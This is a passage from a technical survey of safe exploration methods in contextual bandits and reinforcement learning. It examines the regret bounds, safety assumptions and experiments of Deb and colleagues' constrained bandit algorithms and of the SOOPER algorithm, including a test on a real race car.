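where m is the number of past exploratory rounds and Reg bounds the regression method's total squared error, relative to the best function in its class. The algorithm explores if the result is at most 1+α times the baseline's total cost. The test works without a bound on any single prediction, because a limit on the sum of squared errors also limits the sum of the errors themselves, to the order of √m.

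The regret after T rounds is of order √(KT·Reg) + K·Reg/(κ(κ + Δ_b)), where κ is α times the baseline's lowest cost and Δ_b is the baseline's smallest gap. For neural networks, Reg grows logarithmically with T. A second algorithm, C-FastCB, replaces √T with the square root of the optimal policy's total cost. If the optimal policy costs 0.01 per round, its total cost over 5,000 rounds is 50, so this factor is √50 ≈ 7 instead of √5,000 ≈ 71.

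Deb and colleagues also considered using observed costs plus a margin for chance, as CLUCB2 does, but argued that they could not then limit the number of baseline rounds. Yang and colleagues' budget calculation suggests that they could, because the learner's regret bound already limits its total shortfall in exploratory rounds.

Stating the constraint in costs also changes how much worse than the baseline the learner may do. If the baseline fails in 1% of rounds and α is 0.1, a constraint on failures allows 0.1 extra failures per hundred rounds, while a constraint on successes allows 9.9.

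The guarantee requires that the regression method can represent the true cost function and that the value used for Reg is valid. For neural networks, Deb and colleagues give a proven value only for very wide networks with smooth activation functions and random perturbations of the output. Their experiments use networks of width 100 with ReLU activations, which are not smooth, and leave out the perturbations. They also tune the learning rate and γ by trying several values of each. On a live system, an operator would have to count the losses from all these trial runs.

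The experiments turn classification datasets into bandits. Choosing the correct class gives a loss of 0.01, choosing a wrong one gives a loss of 1, and the baseline always chooses the same class. On all six datasets, the new algorithms had lower regret than CLUCB over 5,000 rounds. Deb and colleagues also report that their algorithms satisfied the constraint in a further test on four datasets with 100 runs each. With ten equally common classes, however, this baseline is as bad as random guessing, so exploration is unlikely to do much worse. The printed margin is also too wide for runs of this length. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the smallest Reg that the theorem allows, it would permit only about 150 exploratory rounds in 5,000 if the learner did no better than this baseline.

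Deb and colleagues leave the stage-wise constraint, which applies to each round separately, for future work. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) studies this constraint, starting with linear rewards and costs.

### A prior policy as a fallback

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that, by contrast, learns a model of the environment with neural networks. SOOPER starts with a cautious prior policy from a simulator or from logged data. It constrains costs, such as collisions, rather than return. In every episode, the expected total cost must stay below a limit d, with later steps counting less. A race car that never moves hits nothing and meets this constraint, so SOOPER's safety guarantee does not ensure that the learner earns even a fraction of the prior policy's return.

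SOOPER can switch to the prior policy at any step of an episode, much as the algorithm of Xu and colleagues switches to its reference policy. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost of taking the learner's proposed action and then following the prior policy. If the limit d is 10, the cost so far is 6 and the estimate is 5, the total of 11 exceeds the limit, so the prior policy chooses the action instead. The estimate comes from simulating the prior policy in the learned model, with an extra cost in states where the model is uncertain.

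The learner plans in the same model. Whenever a simulated episode reaches a point where the prior policy would take over, the simulation ends and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. The learner therefore learns to avoid triggering the prior policy when it can safely earn more on its own. A bonus for visiting uncertain states leads it to collect data that makes the estimates less pessimistic.

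Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER satisfies the constraint in every episode with high probability if the model's error bounds are valid, the dynamics are smooth with known constants and the prior policy is safe. Their regret bound is of order Γ^(7/2)·√N after N episodes, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. The bound grows more slowly than N only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7).

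The regret proof also compares the best safe policy with the prior policy using a ratio of their action probabilities, so a form of importance weight reappears. If the action is a single number between −1 and 1 and the prior policy's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the resulting constant contains a factor of e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹.

If SOOPER is made conservative by defining cost as 1 minus reward, its theory applies only when the baseline is already optimal. The theory assumes that, from every state, the prior policy (here, the baseline) has no higher expected cost than the best safe policy.

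In simulation, Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other methods on five control tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior policy was trained on. Only SOOPER satisfied the constraint in all five tasks, and its returns roughly matched or exceeded those of the other methods where they satisfied it. SOOPER also worked with camera images as input and with a prior policy learned from two million logged transitions.

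In further tests, the learner kept incurring high costs on two tasks when the simulated episodes did not end at the fallback. When it had to learn from scratch instead of starting from the prior policy, it failed to converge within 200 episodes. Raising the penalty for uncertainty made the constraint hold more reliably, so an operator has to choose a good value for it before the first real episode.

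### Guarantees and heuristics

The methods differ in how much of their safety proof still applies to the version that the experimenters ran.

| Method | What the safety proof requires | What the experiments used |
|---|---|---|
| COPTIMIST | a finite set of policies whose episodes overlap | two parameters and a capped margin on MountainCar |
| Deep-learning variant of Daoudi and colleagues | no proof | resampling or disagreement between networks |
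| C-SquareCB | the true cost function in the class and a valid bound on squared error | a small network with tuned settings |
| SOOPER | valid model errors, smooth dynamics and a safe prior policy | disagreement between networks as the error estimate |

The budget test of Du and colleagues and the received-reward estimate in CLUCB2 need none of this and work with any learner, including a neural network. But they slow exploration, because they count each new policy's return as zero until the learner has run it.

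Suppose returns lie between 0 and 200, the baseline earns 100 and α is 0.2. Each new policy then uses up 80 of the budget in advance, which takes four baseline episodes to build up. After 100 exploratory episodes, the margin for luck is about 3,000, which takes 152 baseline episodes to build up. Fitted Q-evaluation might allow exploration sooner, but it would rely on estimates that may be wrong.

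### On a real race car

Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tires without touching them. The controller ran at 60 steps per second, with delays in both the motors and the tracking system. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. In five repetitions, SOOPER satisfied the cost constraint throughout training and ended with roughly twice the prior policy's reward.

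The test is small, and the measured costs are averages, which do not rule out a collision in a single run. It is still stronger evidence about physical systems than the experiments on the return constraint provide. Wu, Kazerouni, Garcelon, Li, Daoudi, Deb and their colleagues all tested their algorithms in simulation or on existing datasets. They could compute the baseline's value exactly or estimate it with as many extra runs as they needed, and violating the constraint did no harm.
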